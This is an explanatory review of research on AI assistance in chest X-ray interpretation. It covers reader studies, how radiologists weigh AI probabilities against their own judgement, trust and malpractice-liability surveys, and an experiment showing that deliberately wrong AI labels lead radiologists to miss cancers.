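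Vision-language models, which take an image and answer in ordinary text, have mostly done worse. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six such models on 247 X-rays. The best found 27% of the nodules, and the worst found one of 154. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers answered 59%, 74% and 81% of 80 questions correctly. Among the general-purpose models, Gemma-4-26B scored 69% on the 71 questions that counted for it, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 45% and Mistral-Small-4-119B 5%. The paper's title suggests that models can answer some questions without the image. If so, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model detected anything.

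These results don't apply to the strongest general models of late 2026, which are much more capable than the models tested. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that general models fail on complex cases because they lack detailed radiological knowledge, but it promotes a specialised model that competes with them. The evidence is firmer for the commercial tools that hospitals buy. The better ones find some abnormalities that radiologists miss, but they also raise many false alarms.

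### What readers do with the AI's help

In 2022 Mannudeep Kalra and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital published a reader study that they ran with Lunit, the maker of the AI software. Morton describes the design in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*. Two senior radiologists, two thoracic radiology fellows and two residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 497 chest X-rays, once with the AI and once without. Two thoracic radiologists supplied the reference standard.

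| Finding | Cases | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 114 | 56.7% | 62.9% | 82.5% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 67.3% | 71.9% | 88.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 149 | 88.9% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 79.2% | 96.5% | 100% |

The percentages are sensitivities. All four improved with AI, and specificity did not fall, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the finding. AI assistance closed more than four fifths of the gap between the readers' sensitivity and the software's for pneumothorax, but only about a quarter of it for nodules. Since the AI found 82.5% of the nodules and the assisted readers reported 62.9%, the average reader must have left out at least one in five of the nodules the software had correctly detected. A likely reason is that a reader who knows where to look can often see the edge of a pneumothorax, whereas a faint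 nodule may still look like a blood vessel.

Across all four findings, the average reader reported about 31 more abnormalities with AI than without, and 14 of these were pneumothoraces. The size of this gain depends on the choice of cases. Pneumothorax appeared on 16% of the Boston X-rays but on about 4% of the consecutive X-rays in the Danish comparison. If it had been as rare in the Boston set as in the Danish one, the same readers and software would have produced a noticeably smaller gain.

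A French study had a better reference standard, because a chest radiologist used CT scans to decide which abnormalities were present. *Using AI to improve radiologist performance in detecting abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Bennani, Regnard and colleagues, 2023) had four thoracic radiologists, four general radiologists and four residents read 500 X-rays of patients who had also had a CT within 72 hours. Using Gleamer's ChestView raised sensitivity in all three groups without lowering specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience*. Some of the researchers were consultants to Gleamer. Patients who need a CT within three days are also not typical, and their X-rays probably show more disease, and more that is hard to interpret, than the X-rays radiologists read on a normal day.

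Several studies have found that the least experienced readers gain the most. In a study presented by the European Society of Radiology, five radiologists and three residents looked for cancer on 519 screening X-rays. With Lunit's software, the residents detected more of the visible cancers and recommended a CT for 70.2% of them, up from 54.7%. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) compared six groups of readers, including radiographers and junior doctors. The junior doctors improved most, and the differences between groups shrank.

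Susanne Gaube and colleagues in Munich compared 106 radiologists with 117 internal medicine and emergency doctors, who were less expert at reading X-rays. According to Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, everyone judged eight X-rays and received diagnostic advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came with a marking on the image and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. The non-radiologists did 5.66% better in the more favourable condition and the radiologists 3.41% better, but only the first difference was statistically significant. Morton does not make clear whether these figures measure the effect of the marking or of the AI label.

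Gaube's experiment compared different kinds of advice, but no one read the X-rays without advice, so it doesn't show how much an AI improves on unaided reading. It does show that the way advice is presented matters more to doctors with less training. The radiologists were 0.32 points more confident, on a seven-point scale, when they believed the advice came from an AI.

More accurate readings may not change patients' care. Healio's *Artificial intelligence improves detection during chest X-ray interpretation* (2024) reports that non-radiologists detected lung lesions more accurately with AI but made much the same clinical decisions.

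### Five residents, four tools and no gain

The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from another Munich team. Lemke and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University tested four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* summarises the results. Five readers with one to six years' experience read the whole set five times, once unaided and once with each tool. Omnicuris' *AI in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes all five as residents. They waited 14 days between sessions and saw the cases in random order. They looked for infiltrates (cloudy areas in the lung, as in pneumonia), effusions, masses in the central chest, pneumothoraces and nodules.

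None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several combinations of reader and tool did worse than the reader alone, because the reader reported more false positives. Three of the five readers became faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident.

Five readers, four tools and five findings give 100 possible comparisons. If the researchers tested each one at the 5% level without correction, about five would look significant by chance, so any single result is weak evidence. The losses are less likely to be due to chance, because false positives explain them and other studies have found the same weakness in the software.

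The reference standard may have put the AI at a disadvantage. It consisted of the final clinical reports, plus CT findings for patients who had a CT, so a correct AI flag could count as a false positive if the original radiologist had missed the finding. Topff and colleagues found one confirmed miss per 717 X-rays, which suggests that such misses are rare, but their count was a minimum.

Lemke's result also casts some doubt on the idea that AI helps the least experienced readers. The readers were residents, the group that improved in the screening study, but none of the four products available to them helped reliably.

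### Draft reports and 20,000 peer reviews

All of these studies tested software that marks or lists findings. A draft report could have a different effect, because the radiologist has to read the text and correct any errors. On November 30, 2026, the company Aidoc released preliminary results for First Read, a model that drafts reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News published the company's announcement as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft. They recorded whether they agreed with each report and whether any discrepancy was likely to matter clinically.

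| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Aidoc describes the chest X-ray result as a 31% reduction in significant discrepancies, which is 1.5 percentage points, or one fewer discrepancy for every 67 reports. That would be a worthwhile improvement in a busy department if the drafts caused it. But the two sets of reports may have differed in their cases or radiologists, and blinding the reviewers protects only against favouritism in the scoring. Peer reviewers can also miss the same cancer that the original radiologist missed.

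First Read is still investigational. The US Food and Drug Administration has granted it a Breakthrough Device Designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026), which is meant to speed up the agency's review but doesn't certify that the product works.

The Chicago hospitals that put a drafting model into live use found no such improvement. According to ScienceBlog's *It Doubled Our Efficiency*, peer review of 800 studies showed no difference in clinical accuracy between reports with and without AI. This doesn't really contradict Aidoc's result, because the review could have detected a large loss of accuracy but was too small to detect a gain of the size that Aidoc reports. If half of the 800 reports had used a draft, Aidoc's discrepancy rates would predict about 13 significant discrepancies in that half and 19 in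 the other, and chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of six.

### Why experience doesn't predict who benefits

A 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists was large enough to examine why AI helps some radiologists and not others, which a study with five or six readers can reveal little about. Each radiologist read 60 chest X-rays from a pool of 324 cases and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. 107 of them read half of their cases with AI and half without, and the other 33 read all of their cases both ways. The readings came from a larger project, with 227 radiologists, on how radiologists weigh the AI's reading against their own.

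The researchers measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard's. If the reference probability of an effusion was 80% and the radiologist's was 65%, the error was 15 percentage points. They defined the benefit of AI as the radiologist's average error without it minus the average error with it, so a negative number meant the AI had made the radiologist less accurate.

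Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Some of that spread is noise, because 60 cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy exactly. After the researchers corrected for this, the half of the group that benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36, so the average benefit across the whole group was less than a tenth of a point. Averaging over 15 findings, many of them rare, may hide larger effects on a few. When radiologists judged only whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect on individuals ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

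The researchers tried to predict which half each radiologist would fall into from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, but the factors didn't predict this either separately or together. The radiologists whom the combined model predicted would benefit less improved by 0.09 points, and those it predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07.

Skill was no better at predicting how much a radiologist benefited from AI. Measuring skill and benefit on the same cases can make less skilled radiologists seem to benefit more, because of regression to the mean. Suppose two equally good radiologists would each typically make ten errors on a set of cases. Reading without AI, one is unlucky and makes 12, while the other is lucky and makes eight. With AI, both make ten. The first seems to have improved by two errors and the second to have worsened by two, even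 though the AI had no effect. The researchers avoided this problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between low skill and high benefit.

Radiologists benefited more from the AI on cases where its probability was closer to the reference standard, both across all findings together and for about half of them individually. This may also explain why a radiologist's background did so little to predict how much the AI helped. The benefit on a given X-ray depends on whether the AI is right where the radiologist is wrong and whether the radiologist believes it, and years of experience don't measure either. The AI also did little to reduce the differences in accuracy between radiologists, since those who were more accurate without it generally remained more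 accurate with it.

The studies in which juniors gained most may have reached a different result from the experiment with 140 radiologists for two reasons. Their groups of juniors were often tiny, with only two residents in Boston and three in the screening study, so one or two unusual readers could have produced the pattern. Some also included emergency doctors or radiographers, whereas the larger experiment tested only radiologists. AI may well help people who have never learned to recognise a subtle pneumothorax, while differences in experience among trained radiologists may matter little. Regression to the mean can't explain the juniors' larger gains, because a reader's job title is fixed before the test begins. A hospital that gave the software only to its junior radiologists would be relying on a pattern that the larger experiment did not find.

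### Why some studies find a gain and others don't

The evidence that AI helps comes from many reader studies, most of them favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, 12 of them on X-rays of various body parts. It found that AI assistance fairly consistently improved readers' performance, especially that of less experienced readers. It also cites a meta-analysis of cancer imaging, not specific to chest X-rays, in which AI raised readers' average sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%.

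The main reason for doubt is the quality of these studies. There were concerns about bias in half of those in the meta-analysis, and many used sets of images in which disease was more common than usual. Of the 21 studies in the review, 18 used old cases and none measured patient outcomes. The review may also have missed studies, because its search of PubMed, the main medical database, included only clinical trials. Vendors were involved in the Boston, Paris and Aidoc evaluations, all of which found a gain. A company has good reason to test its product on findings the product handles well, which could produce a favourable result without any dishonesty.

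Some study designs also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (2026), six radiologists read each X-ray without software and then again with it in the same session, so part of any improvement might have appeared without the software. The Boston and Munich studies are less open to this objection because they used separate sessions.

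Differences between products explain more of the conflict. The radiologists found 43 of the 72 Sheffield cancers by themselves. A tool that found only 15 could help them little, but one that found 56 could help more if they could tell those cancers from the false alarms. Products also tend to be less accurate at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review in which deep-learning systems performed 6% worse on average on outside data, with results ranging from 4% better to 44% worse.

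The amount of disease in the test set may matter as much as the product. Suppose that with AI a reader's sensitivity rises by six percentage points and specificity falls by one. These numbers are invented, but the first is close to the gain for nodules in Boston. If *p* is the share of X-rays with the disease, the reader's overall accuracy changes by

6*p* − (1 − *p*) percentage points.

In a test set where half of the X-rays show disease, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. At a prevalence of 1% it falls by 0.93 points, and at about 14% it doesn't change. The same reader with the same software would therefore look more accurate with AI in a study where disease is common and less accurate in one where it is rare. This could partly explain why a Boston test enriched with disease cases showed a gain and a study of 1,200 consecutive patients in Munich did not.

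Overall accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, which few patients or doctors would accept. Among 10,000 X-rays with 100 cancers, the invented reader would find six more cancers with AI and wrongly flag 99 more healthy people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much earlier treatment helps those six patients and what the 99 go through before a CT clears them, neither of which the Boston and Munich studies measured.

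## How do radiologists weigh the AI's opinion against their own?

A radiologist who thinks a chest X-ray is probably normal, but sees that the AI puts the chance of an abnormality at 40%, has to decide how far to change that judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how 227 radiologists did this. The 140 radiologists whose experience did not predict any benefit from AI took part in the same experiment. Much of the paper is about why an AI that is more accurate than most radiologists does not improve their readings.

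### The experiment

The radiologists judged X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs such as temperature and pulse, and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. The AI, CheXpert, was an academic program from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

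Most participants worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for US hospitals. About 60% had used AI tools before. At the start, the participants read how CheXpert had performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to pass a short quiz. Only 16% said afterwards they thought the AI was inaccurate, so a low opinion of the software can't explain much of what they did.

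Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a different weakness. In the largest, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of four conditions. Nobody saw the same X-ray twice, so memory couldn't interfere, but the researchers couldn't compare one person's answers to the same X-ray with and without AI. So another 33 radiologists, all from the Vietnamese hospital group VinMec, read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In case two weeks was too short to forget the AI's answer, a third group of 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI before reading the same patients with it. In this group, seeing the image a second time could also have changed the answers.

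The reference standard came from five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. They examined all 324 cases along with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart or central chest.

### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

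By itself, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and ranked the cases better than 78% of the participants did. A statistical formula that combined its scores with the participants' probability estimates had an AUC of 0.88 and did better than 86% of them. Most participants could therefore have improved by using the AI well.

The radiologists took the AI's opinion into account. When its probabilities were on the screen, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their average error, the distance between their probability and the experts' yes or no, was 22.6 percentage points with the X-ray alone and 0.3 points higher with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinical history cut the error by 0.9 points, or 4%. With AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this lack of improvement, because participants who could win a $120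 bonus for accuracy did no better than the others.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. The AI gave few patients a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about how such high probabilities affect accuracy.

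The AI also improved readings when the radiologist had been unsure without it, and made them worse when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of this may be regression to the mean. Grouping cases by the AI's score avoids that problem, because the score is the same for the readings with and without the AI.

Even so, a radiologist can reason well and still have a larger error on uncertain cases. Suppose the true chance of an opacity is 40%. A radiologist who answers 10% will be off by 10 points in the 60% of cases without an opacity and by 90 points in the rest, an average of 42 points. One who gives the correct answer of 40% will be off by 48 points on average. A radiologist could therefore score worse after using the AI perfectly. To check whether this explained the results, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what a perfect reasoner would have answered with the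 same information. The AI reduced that reasoner's error, so something else must explain why the radiologists did worse in the middle of the scale.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The explanation rests on a model of how people combine two opinions, and the model uses log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of 1/9 is about −2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of +2.2. The scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. In the model,

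log-odds with AI = *b* × (AI evidence) + *d* × (own log-odds).

The AI evidence is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how often the AI gives this score to patients with the finding divided by how often it gives the same score to patients without it. A positive number favours the finding. The weights *b* and *d* measure how much the AI and the radiologist's own view influence the final answer, and a perfect reasoner would set both to 1. If *b* is larger than *d*, the radiologist shows automation bias. If *b* is smaller, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

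The ratio depends on which patients are used to calculate it. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so a shadow that raises the AI's score has usually raised the radiologist's suspicion already. The right ratio is therefore the one for patients about whom the radiologist holds the same opinion. A radiologist who uses the ratio for all patients counts the shadow twice. The paper's name for this mistake is signal dependence neglect. The ratio for all patients would be enough if the AI's opinion, like a blood test, had no connection to what the radiologist saw.

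In an invented example, a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 10%, and the AI gives a middling score. Among all patients, 27% of those with an opacity get such a score, compared with 6% of those without one, because most healthy chests look clear and score near zero. The ratio is 4.5 and its natural logarithm is +1.5, so the score by itself is evidence of an opacity.

Of 1,000 patients whom this radiologist would rate at 10%, 100 have an opacity. The image features that kept the radiologist from rating these patients lower often raise the AI's score too. Only 20 of the 100 with an opacity get the middling score, because most of the others score higher. Of the 900 without one, 243 get it. The ratio is now 20% to 27%, or 0.74, and its logarithm is −0.3. Of the 263 patients who get the middling score, 20 (7.6%) have an opacity, so for this radiologist the same score is mildly reassuring.

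Agarwal and colleagues estimate that *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, and that radiologists ignore the overlap. The example below uses those weights.

| | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist before seeing the AI | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Correct answer | −2.20 − 0.30 | −2.50 | 7.6% |
| Radiologist who only underweights the AI | −2.20 + 0.26 × (−0.30) | −2.28 | 9.3% |
| Radiologist in the fitted model | 0.88 × (−2.20) + 0.26 × 1.50 | −1.54 | 17.6% |

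A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts their answer in the right direction, but not far enough. When *d* is 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1, the new answer always lies between the old one and the correct one. If it crosses the threshold at which the radiologist would order a CT, the correct answer has crossed it too. Underweighting therefore wastes some of the AI's value, but the AI can still only change decisions for the better.

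Double counting can do harm, because it can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. The radiologist in the last row should have gone down from 10% to 7.6% but instead went up to 17.6%. If the threshold for ordering a CT is 15%, the patient will get a scan they didn't need. Part of the rise comes from *d*, the weight on the radiologist's own view. At 0.88, it would turn 10% into 12.6% even if the AI evidence were zero. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close to 1, but their proof that underweighting is harmless doesn't strictly apply at that value. With *d* at 1, double counting alone would still raise the estimate to 14.1%.

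In this example, giving the AI too little weight reduces the error caused by counting the shadow twice. A radiologist who counted it twice and gave both opinions full weight would answer 33%. If a hospital responded to these results by urging its radiologists to trust the AI more, it could make some of their readings worse.

### How well the model fits

The researchers estimated the weights using data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients' X-rays both with and without AI. They compared three versions of the model, which differ in how much of the overlap the radiologist accounts for. The J-statistic in the table measures how much pattern remains in a version's errors, so a lower number means a better fit.

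| What the radiologist takes into account | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap on all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version without any allowance for overlap fits far better than the other two. It is also the only one that reproduces radiologists' average response to AI scores between 20% and 60%, which was to raise their probabilities when a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. If the AI's scores are accurate and 14.7% of patients have the finding, as in the experiment, the +1.5 in the example corresponds to a score of about 44%, within this range.

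As in the example, the AI evidence favoured one answer by itself and the opposite answer after allowing for overlap in 22.5% of the unaided readings. Seeing the AI raised the average error on those cases by 4.2 points, whereas a perfect reasoner would have reduced it by 8.5. These cases were identified using the radiologists' unaided answers, so chance errors in those answers may exaggerate both error figures.

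Double counting is the better established of the two mistakes. Participants gave the two main findings an average probability of 23%, but by the experts' standard they were present in 14.7% of cases. A reasoner who knew the standard would lower many of these answers even without an AI, and some of that correction may appear in the model as AI evidence. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after adjusting the unaided probabilities to match how often the finding was actually present. The weights were then 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own view, so the automation neglect almost disappeared. The version without overlap still fitted best, but all three fitted much worse than before. The team had registered the experiment in advance but not the method used to estimate and test the model, which is another reason to treat the exact weights with caution.

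### Would it hold in a hospital?

The claim that the AI beats 78% of radiologists depends on treating the five experts as correct. Agarwal and colleagues also scored everyone against other standards, including the pooled answers of the other participants. The last column gives the AI's effect on average error, in percentage points, for radiologists who did not see the clinical history.

| Reference standard | Radiologists whom the AI outperformed | Effect of AI on error |
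|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 78% | +0.3 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 |

AI assistance brings no gain under any of these standards. The one version that suggests a small benefit, of 0.6 points, scores radiologists against the experts' average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. The last two rows suggest that CheXpert is only about as good as the typical participant. If so, radiologists who give it less weight than their own view are making a smaller mistake than it first appears. Part of the large increase in the last row comes from the comparison itself, because a radiologist who shifts toward the AI's reading also shifts away from the readings of colleagues who never saw it.

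The benefit of clinical history is also less certain. The experts had the history when they set the standard, so a radiologist who also has it will tend to agree with them. After the correction for miscalibrated answers, the benefit shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

CheXpert is also old, and participants saw its probabilities without a heat map. Underweighting a more accurate AI would reduce accuracy more, but the AI would still read the same image as the radiologist, so the overlap would remain. A heat map might help more by showing radiologists when the AI had reacted to a shadow they had already considered, so they could avoid counting it twice. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this.

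Participants also didn't find out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn from experience when to believe the AI. Hospital radiologists get at least some feedback from later scans, and the weight they give the AI changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, the study of AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT, followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half of the flags and others almost none. The drop in rejections doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists got better at judging which flags were right, and changes in the software or the patients could also have contributed to it.

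Learning when to believe the AI may depend on how well radiologists know their own limits. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the answers of all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, counting an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. By this measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. Some of this increase may come from the 35 radiologists who were seeing each X-ray for the second time.

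Martin then compared radiologists by calibration, the gap between how confident they were on average and how often they were right. A radiologist who is 95% confident and right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with smaller gaps gained more from AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones gained more. Both results make sense, because a radiologist who makes many mistakes has more to gain from advice but also needs to know which answers are doubtful. The evidence is modest, though. Two other measures of calibration gave no significant result, and neither did an analysis of 140 of the radiologists. Martin also co-wrote the earlier study that proposed the idea.

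### Trust that depends on agreement

Radiologists' views on AI are consistent with the low weight in the model, although the most direct survey is about a different examination. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about software that marks bleeding on head CT scans. About half (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

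Their distrust may be reasonable, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. But radiologists who trust an AI only when it agrees with them won't let it correct their mistakes. Its agreement can still make them more confident, and they may become too confident by again counting the same evidence twice, since both readings are of the same image.

Radiologists who have little trust in the AI can still be influenced by it. In the same survey, 30.8% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only four of the 65 said they looked less carefully at a scan after the AI had marked it negative, but people may not notice or admit such a habit. Experiments on automation bias are a better test of it.

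Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich about what their trust in AI is based on. Seventeen mentioned accuracy and reliability, 16 the institution behind the software, and ten the opinions of colleagues. These are sensible grounds for choosing a product, but they don't help a radiologist decide which of two flags to believe, because a product's reputation is the same for every X-ray. Seven worried that radiologists would come to depend on AI too much, mostly as a problem for the future. One instead thought that trying to catch the software's mistakes would make them more alert.

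### What a jury might think

Radiologists also have a legal reason to side with the AI. If they dismiss a flag that later proves correct, the patient's lawyer can cite it in court. Nearly a third of the radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, and one wrote that the AI could "frame" them.

Research with mock jurors suggests that radiologists have reason to worry about liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI.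 Nearly three quarters did when the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, the share was 50%, so the AI's making the same mistake helped the radiologist only a little. The share fell to a third when jurors were also told how often the AI's negative results are wrong.

Jurors' opinions also depend on when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The lower figure is close to the share in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. The radiologist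 made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to give credit for forming an independent opinion. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

Similar attitudes appear outside radiology. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose before a patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants rated the reasonableness of accepting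 the advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74. The German doctors' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31, so medical training didn't remove the preference for accepting the advice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it similarly.

Mock jurors read a short case description alone and hear no expert witnesses, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. The participants also knew that the patient had come to harm. Nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm, although in LungIMPACT false alarms were far more common than cancers that only the AI had flagged. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one of the researchers behind the follow-up says several biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI. This incentive applies mostly to positive flags, because accepting a flag makes a radiologist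 safer in court, while dropping a suspicion because the AI found nothing gives little protection.

Agarwal and colleagues considered whether such one-sided caution could explain their results. A radiologist who feared liability might raise a probability to match the AI's but never lower one. Their participants did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so caution can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment used past cases and nobody could sue, so it can't show how much fear of lawsuits affects hospital radiologists. In the CT study, radiologists may have rejected fewer flags over two years because they learned to trust the AI or because overruling it felt risky. If they learned which flags to trust, later scans should confirm most of the clots that they now accept but would once have rejected.

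## What do radiologists do when the AI is wrong?

A radiologist who accepts more of the AI's flags will also accept more of its mistakes, unless they can tell correct flags from wrong ones. Researchers test this ability by showing radiologists AI results known to be wrong and counting how often the radiologists accept them.

### Accepting a false alarm and accepting a miss

When the AI raises a false alarm, it marks a spot on the image. The radiologist looks there and usually finds something, such as two crossing ribs or a blood vessel seen end-on, that they might have passed over without the mark. They then have to decide whether it could be a nodule. Ordering a CT feels like the safe choice, but it means an unnecessary scan for a healthy patient.

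When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist may search the unmarked image less thoroughly and never look at the tumour. Or they may notice a faint spot but decide it is only a vessel because the AI did not flag it. In both cases, the patient receives a normal report.

Researchers who study how people use machines distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that borrows these ideas, defines the first as following incorrect advice and the second as missing a problem that the aid did not flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, older automated systems in settings such as aviation also led people to make both kinds of error.

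### Twelve planted errors in 90 chest X-rays

The most direct test with chest X-rays is a 2023 experiment. Six radiologists with one to 14 years' experience read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had a single lung cancer, confirmed by biopsy, and the other half had a CT that showed no nodule.

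The radiologists had no AI in the first session. For the other three, the researchers told them that an AI program had analysed the images and that its AUC was above 0.85. There was no such program, and one of the researchers had chosen the results, which were correct for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12. The researcher had labelled four X-rays of patients with cancer "normal" and eight of healthy patients "abnormal". The label appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud over a video call.

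The labels were the same in all three AI sessions. In one session the radiologists believed that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete it. In the third they again believed that it would stay, but a box also outlined the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled "abnormal". One radiologist saw through the cover story, so the results are from the other five.

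| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | CTs ordered when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Each column covers the same X-rays throughout, so differences between cases can't explain the increases. All the increases are statistically significant except the one for false alarms with a box, which falls just short. When the AI result was correct, the radiologists were more accurate in every AI session than without AI.

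The missed cancers in the first column are more worrying than the false alarms. These radiologists found the four cancers nearly every time unaided, but a wrong one-word label led them to miss a fifth to a third. The false alarms are harder to interpret because the radiologists wanted a CT for half of those healthy patients even without AI. They had no clinical history, they knew that the set contained more disease than usual, and the researchers had described the patients as smokers aged 55 to 75. As in other reader studies, these conditions probably made them more willing to ask for a CT.

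The experiment is also very small. Five radiologists each read four mislabelled cancers per session, which makes 20 readings, so 33.0% is about seven missed cancers and 20.7% is about four. (The percentages come from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole readings.) That is enough to show that wrong results do harm, but it leaves a lot of doubt about how much each remedy helps.

### A box around the suspicious region

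Adding a box around the areas the AI flagged reduced how often radiologists missed four cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though the AI had labelled all four normal and drawn no box on them. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays, which left radiologists more attention for the rest.

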